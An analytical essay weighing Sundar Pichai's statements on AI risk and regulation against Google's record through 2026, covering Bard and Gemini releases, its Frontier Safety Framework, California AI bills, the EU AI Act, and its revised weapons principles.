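Pichai's warning that AI can do harm when a company releases it carelessly would be true even if he had lost no sleep over it, because it depends on the technology and the release. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice about landing a plane is an example. The evidence of hypocrisy also strengthens the case for his remark that AI's values are "not for a company to decide". How much bias to accept in a product is a question of values, and Gennai's answer of 80 or 85% came from a meeting inside Google while the company was hurrying to launch.

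## Where the two sides part, and what Google has done since

Pichai and his critics agree that AI can do harm when a company releases it carelessly, but they disagree about how Google uses its power. If Pichai is right, we would expect Google to release models slowly enough for others to react, accept laws that restrict it, and give outsiders a real say over the values in its products. If Bender and Google's unhappy employees are right, we would expect it to hurry whenever a rival moves, resist laws with penalties, and listen to ethicists only when following their advice requires little sacrifice.

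### Does releasing a product already decide the matter?

On 10 May 2023, 24 days after the broadcast, Google dropped Bard's waiting list and opened the chatbot to more than 180 countries and territories. Hsiao (2023) wrote in *What's ahead for Bard* that Google had recently moved Bard to PaLM 2, a "far more capable" model with better reasoning and coding. Pichai had told Pelley that Google would get users' feedback before releasing more capable models. Hsiao also cited feedback, but Bard had been public for less than two months. That may be enough time to fix some faults in a chatbot, but not for a legislature to pass a law.

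Microsoft had opened its own chatbot to everyone barely a week before Google dropped the waitlist for Bard, according to SlashGear's *Google's Bard AI Just Dropped The Wait List*. Critics would point to that timing, but it is weak evidence that Google was reacting to Microsoft, because Google made the announcement at its annual developer conference, and companies plan such events months ahead.

Google did hold Bard back in one large market, the European Union. The Next Web's *Google releases Bard to the world* (2023) noted that the list of countries where Bard was available left out the whole EU and that Google gave no reason. In June, Ireland's data protection regulator said that Google had not supplied the privacy information it needed, and Bard reached the EU only in July. Because the regulator had legal powers, it could delay the release by about two months without persuading Google that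 waiting was wise.

Google's best answer to the charge of carelessness is the policy for dangerous capabilities that its AI laboratory published in May 2024 and has revised three times since. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Other levels cover large-scale manipulation and models that greatly speed up AI research.

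Google's staff must test a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release, unless the release is low-risk, such as one to a few trusted testers. If the model reaches a critical level, they have to add safeguards and write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees. This process directly addresses the danger in Pichai's "keep me up at night" remark because it requires a decision about harm before deployment.

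But Google makes that decision itself. The framework's section on governance is three sentences long and mentions no outside body. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public, Google promises only to "aim to share relevant information" with governments. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, calls that version an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgment.

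Competition could also weaken the framework. When staff assess the remaining risk of misuse, they may consider what other public models can do. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's release may add little danger. That reasoning is sound for one release, but if every laboratory follows it, the least careful company lowers the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind acknowledges a related problem, writing that some safeguards will protect society only if the whole industry adopts them.

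Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a company can release a model before outsiders see the evidence on its safety. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks and to explain what part outsiders played in testing. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out two weeks later in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

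Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run its safety tests. But Google had just given the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, according to TIME. Google published a short model card, which describes the model and its tests, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it published the detailed results, describing significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

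In August, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group lists 63 signatories from British legislatures, though press reports counted 60. The signatories argued that a model open to anyone on the internet "has been deployed in every meaningful sense", whatever its maker calls it. One of them, the Welsh MP Ben Lake, wrote that "AI safety isn't just for Silicon Valley to decide", which closely resembles Pichai's remark that AI is "not for a company to decide".

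Google replied that it was keeping its promises. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Google told TIME that three private testing groups had also seen the model. But it admitted that it had given the model to the British institute only after the release.

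The complaint does not establish that Google skipped its own tests. The institute's late access does not clearly break the pledge either, since the pledge provided for outside evaluators only "as appropriate". The delay in publishing is harder to defend. Pichai argues that early release lets people see what is happening and respond, but people could use the model for 34 days before Google published the detailed results. OpenAI also published late, taking 22 days to release a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had still published none for Grok 4 when the lawmakers wrote.

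The critics have the stronger argument on this question. Google did test its models before releasing them, but it also chose the release date, the label "experimental" and when outsiders could check its work. Lawmakers could complain only once the product was in use.

### Has Google supported rules that bind it?

Pichai's position implies that Google should welcome a well-made law even when it goes against the company's interests. His critics would expect Google to support regulation in general but resist particular bills. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) tested both predictions in 2024.

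The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or damage public infrastructure, and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Google told legislators that this would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

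A company can oppose one bill without opposing regulation in general. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI scientist at Stanford who once worked for Google, also opposed SB 1047, and other critics feared that it would discourage people from sharing software freely. Pichai had been asking for proportionate rules since 2020. Still, the bill covered only the most expensive systems and the most serious harms, where his own argument for regulation is strongest.

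In March 2025, Google responded to the Trump administration's request for advice on a national AI plan. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google complained that AI policymaking "has paid disproportionate attention to the risks". It asked the administration to support federal preemption, under which a national law would override state laws on frontier models. It also wanted the government to build on existing industry-specific rules and to intervene directly "only where demonstrably necessary".

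Much of this matches Pichai's 2020 article. A single national law would also be simpler than fifty state laws. But Congress had no such law ready, so overriding state laws first would have left frontier models with fewer binding rules. Google proposed that governments and industry develop standards for national security risks and described a "unified national framework", but it did not say that states should keep their powers until Congress had acted.

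Google's tone had also changed. In 2023 Pichai warned that institutions adapt too slowly to AI. Two years later Google told the government in a submission that policymakers had worried too much about the risks of AI. These views are compatible if Google thinks governments have worried about the wrong risks, but the submission gives far more attention to the drawbacks of regulation than to the danger of having too little.

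California tried again with SB 53, a much weaker bill. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic, a rival of Google's, supported the bill. The committee's summary of supporters and opponents does not name Google, but the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. Google funds or belongs to all three groups. That suggests some resistance from Google, but trade groups speak for many companies, so their position is weaker evidence than Google's own letter on SB 1047.

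Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the industry was objecting mostly in private. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Fortune (2025) names Google DeepMind among the laboratories that must comply.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they deploy a new frontier model.

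That last duty addresses much of the British lawmakers' complaint. The committee's analysis defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, and a company would struggle to argue that this excludes a product with hundreds of millions of users. However, the state does not judge whether a framework is strict enough. Google can set its own standard, which the law then requires it to follow.

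The EU's AI Act has bound developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and its timetable allowed the European Commission to start fining them a year later. Google signed the voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the Act, although it warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign. This is the clearest case of Google accepting outside supervision that a competitor resisted, though the Act would have applied to Google even if it hadn't signed.

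The United States still has no federal law on frontier AI safety. In June 2026, the White House issued the order it had been preparing when Pichai called pre-release review "prudent." The order set up a voluntary framework. Lawfare, a legal publication, argued in October that the government was nevertheless running something close to a licensing system, because it had used export controls to force one company to withdraw two models. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but none has passed, and Google does not appear to have publicly endorsed any.

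### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which lists 1,386 signatories, explains that no company or country wants to slow down alone. In 2023, Pichai had given the same reason for not pausing, but the employees also asked the government to help solve the problem. Signatories from Google include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, who leads Google's work on AI safety and alignment.

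The heads of the laboratories followed on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it within hours. That evening Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment", though he noted that the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

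Pichai does not appear to have taken a public position on the call. Amodei, Altman and Musk run their companies, whereas Hassabis chairs Google DeepMind and is Alphabet's chief scientist. His endorsement matters inside the laboratory, but it does not commit Alphabet to delaying a product, which Pichai could do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, reported that Pichai had admitted in July that Google needed to improve at coding but denied that it was falling behind.

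Four days after Hassabis's post, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that none of the labs had said which model it would delay. Two days later, McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that Google was working on state chatbot bills while pushing for loopholes. She wrote that technology companies wanted rules that would exempt some of their key products. Companies often help draft laws, and Pichai had openly offered Google's expertise to regulators in 2020. But a company that uses that role to exempt its own products is deciding which of them society may regulate.

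In October, Manyika told Bloomberg that AI is too important not to regulate, repeating Pichai's line from 2023. *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he added that capability "should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities". By then Google had been saying for more than six years that AI needs regulation. It has most firmly supported rules in general and a code attached to an existing law. When California proposed liability for catastrophic harm, Google opposed it. The critics' prediction fits this record better than Pichai's does, although his preference for proportionate, uniform rules explains some of it.

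### Do ethicists have authority or only a seat?

Google had tried to bring in outside ethicists and philosophers four years before Pichai told Pelley that they should take part in developing AI. In March 2019 Kent Walker announced an external advisory council of eight members, including Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, and Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who writes on ethics. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss hard cases under Google's AI Principles.

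The council lasted nine days. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter demanding the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. One member resigned. On 4 April Google closed the council, telling Vox that it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

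Google dissolved the council because of a dispute over who deserved a seat, not because of its advice, since it had not given any. If society is to decide AI's values, its representatives will include people whom many of Google's employees find offensive. Unlike an elected body, Google had no procedure for choosing among them that both sides would accept. The council also lacked power, because Google had picked its members, could ignore their recommendations and could disband it.

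Google DeepMind employs philosophers and social scientists who work on the problem Pichai raised. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher there, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should not try to find the one true morality and build it into a machine, because people disagree too deeply about morality. He proposed looking instead for principles that people with different beliefs could all regard as fair.

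In April 2023, the month of the broadcast, Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and other colleagues published an experiment on how to find such principles. Participants in a tree-harvesting game chose a rule for an AI assistant, which could either raise the group's total harvest or help the worst-placed player. People who did not yet know their own position chose to help the worst-placed player more often than those who did. The method comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choose fairer rules when they can't tell which rules will favour them.

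This work has substance and weakens the suspicion that Google keeps ethicists only for show, but it does not give them authority over products. Under the Frontier Safety Framework, release decisions go through "legal, compliance, and safety reviews", and Google DeepMind assigns no vote to ethicists. The framework covers only severe dangers, so it does not settle how Gemini should discuss abortion. When Weidinger signed the July 2026 statement, she warned against "a mindless race" without assurances on governance. Like everyone who commented there, she spoke for herself, not her employer.

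Google's decision about weapons is a clearer test because it changed a published commitment. Pichai announced the AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. He promised that Google would not design AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, which contained both pledges. It published a new version of the Frontier Safety Framework the same day.

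In a blog post announcing the change, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018 and that countries were competing for leadership in "an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They argued that democracies should lead and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security. Google did not say who had approved the change, but the company's leadership made the decision, and no outside council or legislature took part.

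There is a serious argument that the revision brought Google closer to Pichai's principle. Unlike Google's executives, elected governments answer to voters for how they defend a country, so a company that refuses to sell them a lawful technology imposes its own values on a public matter. By that reasoning, the 2018 ban was not a decision for Google to make.

The argument would be stronger if Google had handed over the decision, but it still chooses which contracts to accept and which governments count as sharing its values. The revised principles still commit Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which limits what it can build. But Google's leaders interpret those commitments, and an employee who objects to a weapons contract can no longer cite a published promise against it.
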